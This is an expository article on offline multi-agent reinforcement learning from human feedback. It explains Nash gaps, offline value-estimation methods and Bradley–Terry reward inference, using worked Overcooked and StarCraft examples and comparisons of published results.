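# Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning without the true reward function

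## The problem: several agents, a fixed dataset and no rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function, the function that assigns these rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person instead picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the agent learns from many such choices. Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback (MARLHF) extends this to several agents that act in the same environment and learn only from a fixed dataset of behaviour and comparisons collected beforehand.

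### What one record contains

One example is Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified research version of it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 time steps, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns every cook a reward of 20. At each step a cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to pick up or put down an onion.

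The paper that posed the offline MARLHF problem, *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Zhang and colleagues, uses Overcooked in its experiments, with two agents, episodes of 400 steps and 960 recorded trajectories. A trajectory is the full list of states and joint actions in one episode, where a joint action consists of one action from each cook. Suppose that the cooks serve five soups in trajectory A and three in trajectory B. The game would have paid each cook 100 in the one and 60 in the other. The record of this comparison contains

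- trajectory A: 400 states and 400 joint actions,
- trajectory B: the same,
- a preference label for cook 1, with the value +1 (A is better for cook 1),
- a preference label for cook 2, also +1.

The data doesn't include the totals of 100 and 60 or show where in the 400 steps A pulled ahead. The learner has two binary labels in place of the 1,600 rewards, one for each cook at each step of both trajectories, that an ordinary dataset would hold.

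In general, a dataset holds M such records, each written (τ, τ′, o), where τ and τ′ are trajectories of H steps and o is a list of n labels, one per agent, each +1 or −1. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format and allows the two trajectories to come from different behaviour policies. A behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the recordings, and the learner does not know it.

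Each agent has its own label because agents can prefer different recordings. The two labels in the Overcooked record agree because both cooks earn the same reward. But if two cars meet at a junction and one yields, the other driver may well prefer that recording while the driver who yielded prefers a different one.

Both papers assume that the labels reflect a true reward function, and that the larger a trajectory's lead in total reward, the more often it is preferred (the Bradley–Terry model). This holds by construction in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who computed the labels from the total rewards (returns) instead of collecting them from people, and then hid the returns from the learner. "Human feedback" in the method's name refers to its intended use.

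### Markov games, equilibria and the Nash gap

The setting is a Markov game with n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, an initial state and H steps. At each step h, all the agents act at once. The state $s_h$ and the joint action $a_h$ determine the reward $R_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)$ of each agent i and the probabilities of the next state. With n = 1, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

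A *policy* $\pi_i$ for agent i gives the probability of each of its actions in each state at each step. The policies of all the agents together form a joint policy π, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone's policy except agent i's. The *value* of π for agent i is the total reward that the agent collects on average when everybody follows π:

$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

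A *best response* of agent i to the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that gives agent i the highest value it can reach while those policies stay fixed. The other agents are then part of agent i's environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent problem.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which the agents choose their actions independently and each one already plays a best response to the rest. No agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. The *Nash gap* measures how far a joint policy is from that condition. It adds up what each agent could gain by switching to a best response:

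$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right).$$

Every term is zero or positive, so the gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. A gap of α guarantees that no single agent can gain more than α. The converse costs a factor of n: if no agent can gain more than α, the gap may still be as large as nα. (Nika and colleagues give α here as well, which their definition does not support. Their theorems bound the gap itself, so the slip does no damage.)

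A two-by-two game illustrates the calculation. Two cooks stand at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for one. Each can go or wait. If both go, they block each other, and if both wait, nothing happens. If one goes and the other waits, both get through, and the one who went first does better. Unlike in Overcooked, each cook has its own reward. The first number in each cell is cook 1's reward.

| | Cook 2 goes | Cook 2 waits |
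|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1 goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Cook 1 waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If each cook tosses its own fair coin to decide, the four cells are equally likely and each cook's value is (0 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. If cook 2 keeps tossing its coin, cook 1 would average 1 by always going, since it gets 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and 0.5 by always waiting. Cook 1's best response is therefore to go, for a gain of 0.25. The game is symmetric, so cook 2 could also gain 0.25, and the Nash gap is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If both cooks always go, each has a value of 0 and could get 1 by waiting, so the gap is 2. If cook 1 goes and cook 2 waits, switching alone would lower cook 1's value from 2 to 0 and cook 2's from 1 to 0, so the gap is 0 and this is a Nash equilibrium.

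Reversing the cooks' roles gives a second equilibrium. In a third, each cook goes with probability 2/3. Each then gets 2/3 whichever action it takes, so neither has a reason to change. But both cooks got more from the fair coins, 0.75 each, even though the Nash gap there was 0.5. A small Nash gap is evidence only of stability. The outcome may not be good for any agent, and the gap does not determine which of several equilibria the agents should choose.

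Computing a Nash equilibrium is also hard in all but simple games, so part of Nika and colleagues' work uses a weaker notion, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which does not require the agents to choose independently. Suppose the two cooks follow a shared coin toss. On heads, cook 1 goes and cook 2 waits, and on tails they swap roles. Each gets 1.5 on average. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither cook can gain by committing to a different policy before the toss while the other still follows the coin. Always going would yield 1 on average and always waiting would yield 0.5, so neither cook gains by deviating. Independent policies could not produce this arrangement, because cooks who randomize independently would sometimes collide and sometimes both wait.

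Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find, because agents approach one together when they use no-regret learning, a family of methods in which each agent repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that would have served it well so far. However, the agents need a shared source of randomness when they act. In a game of many steps, the joint policy may also depend on earlier states, whereas the policies defined above depend only on the current state and step.

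### When the agents form a team

In a *cooperative game* all the agents have the same reward function. Most practical work on preferences in multi-agent learning concerns cooperative games, usually ones where each agent sees only part of the state. The learner may use the full recording of everyone's behaviour during training, but each resulting policy must run separately and choose actions using only what its own agent has observed so far. The agents in Overcooked also share a reward, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes it as a fully observable game.

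When agents share a reward, a single label for the team can replace the n separate ones. *O-MAPL* (2025), one of the main practical methods, learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories labelled in this way. The natural measure of success also changes, to the reward the team actually earns. A joint policy with the highest possible team value is always a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could raise its own reward would raise everybody's, but a Nash equilibrium can have a much lower value. Suppose a team earns 10 if both cooks make onion soup, 1 if both make tomato soup, and nothing if they mix ingredients. Two cooks who make tomato soup have a Nash gap of zero, because either would spoil the soup by switching alone, yet they earn a tenth of what they could. Results for cooperative methods and theorems about the Nash gap concern different measures, and a good score on one is weak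 evidence about the other.

### Where the problem came from

Zhang and colleagues released their paper in September 2024 with "multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback" (MARLHF) in its title. In January 2025 they renamed the problem preference-based multi-agent reinforcement learning (PbMARL), which fits the paper better because its labels came from a formula rather than from people. Nika and colleagues still used MARLHF in 2026, and called research on it "remarkably limited". *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) addresses a different problem. It uses an equilibrium to align one language model with a general model of people's preferences.

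Zhang and colleagues introduced the task of finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, where the agents' interests may partly conflict, from an offline dataset that contains only preferences. Their abstract's claim to "initiate the study" of multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback is too broad, because earlier papers had studied cooperative settings. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, had already announced the first investigation of preference-based learning with several agents, using a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. In March 2024, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues presented a method that infers rewards for cooperative tasks in *Decoding Global Preferences*. Kang, Lee and Yun presented another, *DPM*, at a workshop that year and tested it on teams of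 units in the game StarCraft.

They wanted this for two reasons. The first is that good reward functions are hard to write for several agents at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M³HF*, observe that reward design for several agents often leads to suboptimal or misaligned behaviour. This happens even in Overcooked, where the reward is simply 20 points per soup. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the kitchen also stocks tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents that train on the game's reward learn to cook only onions. If a human partner dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes, the agent ignores those moves, and the two of them make worthless soups of mixed ingredients. The reward function has no term for what the partner likes, but a comparison between two recordings could reflect it.

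The other reason is that systems of several language models, working together or against each other, will need to be aligned as a group. So far this is little more than a motive. The agents in the Overcooked experiments pick one of six moves in a kitchen, which is much simpler than what such systems do, and the experiments do not test whether the methods would carry over.

### What makes it hard

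In the more familiar kind of preference learning, the agent keeps acting while it learns. It collects new trajectories and asks a person to compare two that it is unsure about, as in the method of Bhambri and colleagues. In the offline setting, the learner may not act in the environment and must learn, in the words of *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), "without further query" to whoever supplied the labels. That paper concerns a single language model, but the same rule applies with n agents. They cannot collect more data or labels to resolve what the M records leave uncertain.

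Three things make the problem difficult, and it helps to consider them separately because methods that address one often do nothing about the others.

The learner has to infer a reward for every step from labels that compare whole trajectories. With n agents, it has to do this n times, once from each agent's labels, and many reward functions will fit the same labels about equally well. Nika and colleagues identify this as the main challenge of their problem. A guarantee must hold for every set of reward functions that is plausible given the data, and a joint policy that is close to equilibrium under one set may be far from it under another.

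Going through the passage is worth 2 if the other cook waits and nothing if the other cook goes, so the value of each action depends on what the other agent does. If the other agent's policy were known and fixed, this problem would disappear. Bhambri and colleagues point out that their human-robot game then reduces to single-agent preference learning, and they treat that case as a loose upper limit on what an algorithm can achieve. People also seem to find a fixed plan easier. In their study of 20 lay users on a soup-cooking task, everyone who followed a predetermined plan succeeded, while having to adapt to the partner slowed people down and frustrated them. In MARLHF no policy is fixed, so the learner must choose all of them together, and changing one may change the best responses of the others.

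**Fixed data.** Suppose that every recording from the passage shows cook 1 going and cook 2 waiting. This is an equilibrium, but the dataset can't show that it is, because the Nash gap depends on what would have happened if cook 2 had gone as well, or if cook 1 had waited. Coverage is the question of which recordings the learner needs. Where recordings are missing, the learner relies on estimates, and when it looks for the policy with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated (extrapolation error). An agent that was free to act would try the policy, see it fail and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't do this, even if every recording includes the rewards.

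## Offline multi-agent methods that use recorded rewards

If the kitchen recordings included rewards, each step would be a record (s, a, r, s′) of the state, the joint action, the team's reward and the next state. Researchers have studied this version of the problem for longer than the version without rewards, and many preference methods use its algorithms after estimating a reward. It is still hard because extrapolation error remains and agents that learn from old recordings of each other can end up with incompatible policies. Nearly all of this work is on cooperative games, so the agents share a single reward r.

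### How unseen actions inflate value estimates

Most of the methods estimate an action-value function Q(s, a), the total reward that the team can expect if it takes joint action a in state s and acts well from then on. Q-learning, the standard way to fit this function, moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward r comes from the recording, but the maximum is over every joint action available in s′, and the recordings may contain only one of them. For the others, the neural network that represents Q extrapolates from the other states and actions it was fitted to.

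Suppose that there is no discounting and that s′ has five possible actions, each truly worth 10. The network values the recorded action correctly and the other four at 7, 9, 11 and 13, so its errors average zero. But the target for the previous step uses the maximum, 13, which makes it 3 too high. This error carries into the target one step earlier, where taking another maximum may add to it. If each of ten steps added 3, the value of the first state would be 30 too high. The data cannot correct this error because they contain no record of what follows the action valued at 13.

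*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) identifies causes of extrapolation error besides actions missing from the dataset. In a random environment, a few recordings of an action can give a biased picture of what follows it. Training also samples the dataset uniformly, so the network fits common actions well and rare ones poorly, even when there is enough data on both. Behaviour cloning would avoid these errors by imitating the recordings, but it cannot easily improve on the behaviour policy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). To improve, the learner has to estimate the value of other actions, which is where the error arises.

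Adding agents makes it much harder for a dataset to cover the possible joint actions. One agent with five actions has five values to estimate in each state, while eight such agents have 5⁸ = 390,625, one for each joint action. A thousand recordings of the same state would cover at most 0.26% of these joint actions. Even if every agent had tried each of its own actions many times, nearly all the combinations would be missing. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rate at which errors spread from unseen inputs to seen ones depends on how large the action space is relative to the dataset. The chance of departing from a recorded joint action also grows with the number of agents. If each of eight agents independently departs from it with a probability of 10%, the team departs from it 57% of the time.

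The general remedy is pessimism, which means using a low estimate of a policy's value where there is little data. The learner then departs from well-recorded behaviour only when an alternative looks better even on the low estimate. Some methods do this indirectly, by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

### Agents that do not fit together

Two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Half of the recordings contain (left, left) and the other half (right, right), so every recorded reward is 1. If we fit each agent's policy separately to its own recorded actions, each agent goes left half of the time, as it does in the data. But the agents choose independently, so each of the four possible pairs occurs a quarter of the time. The team therefore earns 0.5 on average, although neither mismatched pair occurs in the dataset.

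The rewards are no help here, because left earned each agent 1 on average and so did right. If (right, right) had earned 2, a method that favours well-rewarded actions would move both agents to the right and the mismatches would disappear. (So, incidentally, would a wrong reward that happened to favour one side.)

A different failure occurs when agents keep improving against recordings of partners whose policies have since changed. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) names the common approach "Best Response Under Data", in which each agent adjusts its own action to suit whatever the others did in the recording. The paper gives an example with two agents that choose numbers. Suppose the reward is the product of the two numbers, and in the recording agent 1 chose +1 and agent 2 chose −1. Agent 1 does better against −1 by going negative, and agent 2 does better against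 +1 by going positive. If both switch, their numbers still have opposite signs and the reward is still negative.

Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODA* that more data would not necessarily solve this problem. Even if the recordings cover everything the current policies might do, the partners' recorded actions come from the old behaviour policy, so each agent learns to suit partners who no longer act that way. In online learning, fresh data reflects every change of policy, so the agents can adapt to one another.

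### Training together, acting separately

Most cooperative methods train on everyone's recordings but run each policy separately, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. It allows a value function for the whole team during training, but a separate agent cannot search for the best joint action, because it doesn't know what the others see. *Value decomposition* gets around this. VDN (value decomposition networks) writes the team's value as a sum,

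$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(z_i, a_i),$$

where $z_i$ is what agent i has observed so far. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network, the mixer, whose output never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a) = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n; s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

In either case, if every agent picks the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the joint action has the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Eight agents with five actions each therefore compare 40 individual action values instead of the values of 390,625 joint actions. The team's reward is part of the target for $Q_{\text{tot}}$, and training passes any error back through the sum or the mixer to every $Q_i$, so a wrong team reward can mislead all the agents.

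Neither form can represent every game. In the left–right example, fitting VDN to the two recorded pairs gives $Q_1(\text{left}) + Q_2(\text{left}) = 1$ and $Q_1(\text{right}) + Q_2(\text{right}) = 1$, so the four numbers add up to 2. The two mismatched pairs use the same four numbers, so their values also add up to 2, and at least one of these pairs gets a value of 1 or more although it earns nothing. QMIX can't represent this game either. Because (left, left) earns more than (left, right), agent 2's value for left would have to exceed its value for right, but because (right, right) earns more than (right, left), the reverse would also have to hold.

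A mixer can still represent many value functions that a sum cannot. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) trained a mixer and VDN, which sums the agents' values, on a two-step game with a safe branch worth 7 and a risky branch worth up to 8. VDN undervalued the risky branch and chose the safe one, while the mixer learned to get 8.

Mixers still have a poor reputation offline. *O-MAPL* combines its agents' values linearly, partly because a two-layer mixer often overfits when data are limited. Lee and colleagues found that a mixer can also be unstable. On expert recordings from a simulated robot task, its value estimates grew exponentially, while those from sums and separate value functions stabilised. They attribute this to the mixer coupling the agents' errors. Their derivation is loose, because the large operator norm it relies on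 does not by itself make an update expand, but the measured growth is clear. To stop the growth, they rescale $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and its target by the spread of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ in each training batch. This changes the size of the updates but not the values that minimise the error, and the estimates then stayed stable.

### The main families, and where the reward enters

The oldest idea is to restrict the actions. Multi-agent BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) takes the maximum in the target only over actions that a model of the behaviour policy considers likely. ICQ (implicit constraint Q-learning) goes further and uses only recorded actions. Where μ is the behaviour policy, its target is

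$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mu}\!\left[ \frac{1}{Z(s')} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s', a')}{\beta}\right) Q(s', a') \right],$$

with Z a normalising constant. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, each with a weight proportional to exp(Q/β). The temperature β sets how strongly the method prefers high values. So the reward enters through r in the target and again, exponentiated, through the weights. A wrong reward can't make ICQ favour an action that nobody recorded, but it can make it imitate the wrong recordings, and β determines how badly. An error of 0.5 in Q multiplies an action's weight by about 1.7 when β is 0.9, and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

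In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026) apply a harder filter. They train teams of robots with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for failing the task. They estimate the team's expected return after revealing one agent's action at a time, and credit each agent with the change its action makes (its *advantage*). Each policy then imitates only its own steps that have a positive advantage. The reward therefore determines which data the learner uses, and an error matters only if it flips the sign of an advantage, which discards a good step or admits a bad one. Xu and colleagues report large gains, such as 44% in success rate with real robot arms, but their pipeline also includes online learning, so these gains are weak evidence for the filter itself.

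*Conservative* methods leave the maximum over all actions in place and push the values of unseen actions down. In its usual form, CQL (conservative Q-learning) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s, a') - Q(s, a)\right],$$

where both averages run over the recorded steps. The second term lowers whichever actions have the highest values and raises the recorded one. With several agents, the sum runs over joint actions. CFCQL, a later variant, works out the penalty agent by agent instead. OMAR, which *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2021) introduced, changes how the policy uses the conservative values. Policies that climb the gradient of Q can get stuck at a local peak, so OMAR also samples candidate actions and steers the policy towards those with the highest values.

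The penalty in CQL has no reward term. If a recorded action's reward is 5 too high, the target raises the action's value by 5, and the penalty doesn't correct the error because the action is in the data. This kind of pessimism protects against overvaluing actions missing from the data, but not against mistaken rewards, whereas methods with guarantees for MARLHF also use a low estimate of the reward. OMAR's search could worsen the problem, since it is better at finding actions with high estimated values, even when those estimates are wrong.

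Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the maximum altogether. It fits a second function V(s) to the upper range of the values of the recorded actions in each state, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. It does so by minimising the average of

$$\ell_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} \kappa u^2 & \text{if } u > 0,\\ (1-\kappa)u^2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

with κ above one half. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, an ordinary average gives V = 5, but κ = 0.9 gives V = 9, close to the best recorded action. OMIGA builds a team version of this idea, in which a decomposed global value function supplies one value function per agent.

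The lopsided loss also means that rewards that are too high distort V far more than rewards that are too low. If both actions are really worth 0 but a mistaken reward makes one look worth 10, V rises from 0 to 9. If both are really worth 10 but a mistaken reward makes one look worth 0, V falls only from 10 to 9.

AlberDICE and ComaDICE work with how often a policy visits each state and action. Write $d^\pi$ for these frequencies under policy π and $d^\mu$ for those in the data. The basic objective is

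$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D(d^\pi \,\|\, d^\mu),$$

where D measures how far the two distributions differ. Solving this gives each recorded step a weight, by which the policy then imitates it. The reward appears directly in the objective. Since $d^\pi$ has to be a distribution that some policy can produce, a reward that is too high in one state also draws weight to the steps that lead there, which may be many steps away. AlberDICE optimises one agent at a time against the current policies of the others, so once agent 1 leans left in the left–right example, agent 2 has a reason to lean left as well.

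Sequence models learn to continue the recordings as a language model continues text. MADT (multi-agent decision transformer) trains an actor to predict each agent's recorded action from its observation history, and a critic to predict the return from the states. The actor is therefore a behaviour cloner, and the reward affects only the critic, which MADT needs for later online training. Other versions also give the actor the return still to come, and the user requests good behaviour by entering a high value. Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) found in *Oryx* that MADT consistently did better with this input. In these versions, a wrong reward attaches the wrong returns to the recordings, so entering a high return makes the actor imitate the wrong behaviour.

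*Oryx*'s own algorithm joins a sequence model to ICQ's weights, so it inherits ICQ's exposure to wrong rewards. The agents choose in turn, and each one sees the choices of those before it:

$$\pi(a \mid z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid z, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Here z is everything the agents have observed so far. In the left–right example, agent 2 would see that agent 1 went left and follow. Formanek and colleagues tested this in a maze where two agents must pick different colours on the first step and then each walk to the goal of its colour. Trained only on successful recordings, Oryx solved 94% of episodes. Without the turn-taking it solved none, and ICQ also solved none, with or without a mixer. Independent choices should still differ half of the time, so a score of zero means something besides the choice of colour also went wrong. Turn-taking is incompatible with strict decentralised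 execution because agents must know the others' choices before they act.

The last family of methods trains the agents in a simulation. MOMA-PPO, which Barde and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a model of the environment from the recordings and trains the agents together inside it. This lets them adapt to each other's current policies, which they could not do if they learned only from recorded partners. But the simulation has to supply a reward at every step, including steps unlike any in the data. The agents can seek out situations where that reward is wrongly high, so this family is probably the most vulnerable to a bad reward function.

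Hedman and colleagues train a diffusion model on the recorded trajectories. The model generates synthetic trajectories by removing noise step by step, and they steer each sample towards actions that the current policies would take. The synthetic trajectories therefore change as the agents learn, but stay near the recorded ones. In their experiments, this resolved coordination failures in small polynomial games. The recorded trajectories include the rewards, so a mistake in the rewards would reappear in the synthetic data.

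### How the families compare now

Scores from before 2024 are mostly of historical interest because the comparisons behind them were poor. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) examined the five papers that introduced ICQ, OMAR, MADT, CFCQL and OMIGA. All five claimed to beat a multi-agent CQL, but they used that name for markedly different algorithms. Two plausible versions, one with QMIX and one with a central critic, ranked differently from one StarCraft battle to the next. No battle appeared in all five papers. Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines, including behaviour cloning and independent learners with a CQL penalty, on the original datasets they could obtain. On 35 of 47 datasets, the better baseline equalled or beat the best published result. Taking the better of two baselines favours them slightly, but hardly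 enough to explain this result.

Lee and colleagues have since run the best controlled comparison, with 16,384 training runs on continuous control tasks. They varied how to represent the team's value, how to learn it and how to turn it into a policy. The learning method, which separates IQL from its rivals, made little difference. Mixers, with the rescaling described above, came first or second in 17 of 24 combinations. Policies trained by weighted imitation of recorded actions were steadier than policies trained to maximise Q with a penalty for straying from the data. The latter sometimes did well on expert recordings but often did much worse on other data. These are the best results over several settings of the weight in the policy step, so they show what is possible with good tuning. The study left out explicit penalties like CQL's, so it can't be used to rank the conservative methods.

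A wider comparison has to rely on figures that researchers copied from one another. The table gives win rates in percent from the Oryx paper for three StarCraft battles. Each result uses the highest-quality dataset for that battle, and the column headings give the number of units on each side.

| Method | Approach | 2 against 64 | 5 against 6 | 6 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitation, no reward | 31.2 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
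| BCQ | Action constraint | 35.6 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| ICQ | Action constraint | 28.7 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| CQL | Conservative values | 44.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| OMAR | Conservative values | 28.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| OMIGA | Implicit values | 40.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| AlberDICE | Distribution correction | 42.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| ComaDICE | Distribution correction | 55.0 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Oryx | Sequence model with ICQ weights | 89.5 | 27.3 | 9.7 |

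Apart from ComaDICE and Oryx, the methods score close to behaviour cloning, which ignores the reward, and several score below it in the third battle. Oryx scores far higher than the others in two of the three battles. It matched or beat the best earlier result on 54 of the 65 datasets that Formanek and colleagues tried. They ran only Oryx themselves and took the other methods' scores from other papers, which risks errors. For a fourth battle, ICQ and OMIGA have identical means and spreads on all three datasets, which looks like a copying error.

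MADT is not included in the results for these battles, but it appears in a separate set of results that uses different data and reports average return. In the 5-against-6 battle, MADT scores 16.8, close to Oryx's 16.5 and well above ICQ's 11.0 and CQL's 7.4. DoF, a diffusion-based method, scores 17.7. In a simulated warehouse with two agents, behaviour cloning scores 8.8, AlberDICE 11.2 and Oryx 13.2.

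In Connector, a grid game in which each agent has five actions and leaves a trail that blocks the others, Oryx stayed near expert level with 23 agents, while ICQ with a mixer reached about a quarter of that level. The gap remained large up to 50 agents. However, according to the paper's appendix, independent ICQ learners did better than ICQ with a mixer, so the comparison may overstate Oryx's advantage.

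The newest methods mostly generate joint actions with diffusion models or the related flow models. *G2MAF* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for a task in which agents must spread out to cover landmarks, where 100 is roughly expert level. On recordings of medium quality, ICQ, CQL and OMAR score between 29 and 48, and DOM2, a diffusion method, scores 79. Zou and colleagues' own method scores 60 on these recordings and leads on most of the other datasets. The scores come from papers with different data splits and scales, so small differences between them mean little. The method takes the joint action that a trained flow model proposes and moves it a small step in the direction that raises a central critic's estimate of the team's return. The reward therefore affects actions while the agents are running, and a wrong reward would push every action slightly in the wrong direction.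 Like Oryx, the method gives up decentralised execution, since one coordinator receives all the observations and sends out the actions.

Rewards also affect these results through tuning choices outside the training objective. Zou and colleagues report the best step size for each dataset. On the StarCraft battles in the table, Formanek and colleagues set Oryx's temperature to 0.9 for good data, 0.3 for medium and 0.1 for poor, judging data quality by the average recorded return. The ranking of methods can also depend on when training stops. In one StarCraft battle, Formanek and colleagues found QMIX with a CQL penalty ahead of behaviour cloning after 25,000 training steps but behind it after 50,000. A learner with only preference labels has no recorded returns to guide these choices, so it might not reach the published scores even with a perfect estimate of the reward.

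## Inferring a reward from comparisons

Most of the offline methods above need a reward for every recorded step. A learner with only preference labels must estimate these rewards, and nearly all work on this problem uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Write $G_i(\tau)$ for the total reward of agent i in trajectory τ. The model gives the probability that agent i's label favours τ over τ′ as

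$$P(o_i = +1) = \sigma\big(G_i(\tau) - G_i(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function σ maps a lead of zero to a probability of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the lead grows. If the two totals are 3 and 2, the lead is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 27 out of 100 labels on this pair would favour the worse trajectory.

To estimate the reward, the learner takes a family of reward functions with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and looks for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising

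$$L_i(\theta) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sigma\Big(o_{i,m}\big[G_\theta(\tau_m) - G_\theta(\tau'_m)\big]\Big).$$

When the estimated lead is 1, a label adds 0.31 to this loss if it agrees with the estimate and 1.31 if it contradicts it. If 73 of 100 labels for one pair favoured τ, the best-fitting lead would be log(73/27), or about 0.99.

### What the labels leave open

Adding 10 to every trajectory's total reward leaves the differences between totals unchanged, so it does not affect the probability of any label. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes this freedom by requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero. When all trajectories have H steps, the choice of constant does not affect how policies rank, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. When episodes can end early, a constant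 added to each step's reward does matter, because a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the episode and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

The labels also do not determine how a trajectory's total reward is divided among its steps. Suppose that in every Overcooked recording, a cook who picks up a dish goes on to serve a soup in it. Giving the reward of 20 for picking up the dish instead of for serving the soup then leaves the total of every recorded trajectory unchanged and fits the labels equally well, but an agent trained on this reward may learn to pick up a dish, put it down and pick it up again. If two reward functions give the same total for every possible trajectory, recorded or not, every policy has the same value under both. An offline algorithm may still do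 better with one of them, because discounting and estimation errors depend on when the reward arrives.

The scale of the reward depends on an assumption about noise. A more general form of the model divides the lead by a temperature T before applying σ. Doubling T and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels can determine only the ratio of the rewards to T. Zhu and colleagues set T to 1, as most researchers do. A lead that wins 73% of the labels then equals 1, and a lead that wins 95% equals 2.9. The two Overcooked recordings worth 100 and 60 points differ by 40, for which the model predicts a wrong label less than once in 10¹⁷ comparisons. If we count soups instead of points, the lead is 2 and the model predicts that 12% of the labels are wrong. With T fixed at 1, the choice of unit therefore changes how often the model expects raters to make mistakes on the same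 recordings.

Error-free labels do not determine the scale of the reward. Once a reward function ranks every pair correctly, doubling it lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without bound unless the size of the parameters is limited.

### Several agents, several scales

The scale of the inferred reward does not affect which policy is best for a single agent. When there are several agents, the reward inferred from each agent's labels has its own scale, so the labels cannot be used to compare one agent's gain with another's loss.

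Multiplying agent i's reward by a positive number multiplies the values of all its policies by that number, so its best responses and the Nash equilibria stay the same. But the joint policy that maximises the sum of all agents' rewards can change. Suppose the two cooks meet at the passage again and cook 1 is in a hurry, so it gets a reward of 4 for going first. If both go or both wait, neither gets anything.

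| | Cook 1's reward | Cook 2's reward | Sum | Cook 2's reward times 5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1 goes first** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| **Cook 2 goes first** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

Both rows are equilibria before and after the rescaling, but the row with the larger sum changes. Differences between raters could easily cause such a rescaling. Cook 2 gains 1 by going first, so at a temperature of 1, 73% of cook 2's labels favour the recording in which it does. If a more careful rater favours that recording 99.3% of the time, the fitted reward difference is about 5 instead of 1. A method that adds up the estimated rewards would then send cook 2 first only because cook 2's labels were more consistent.

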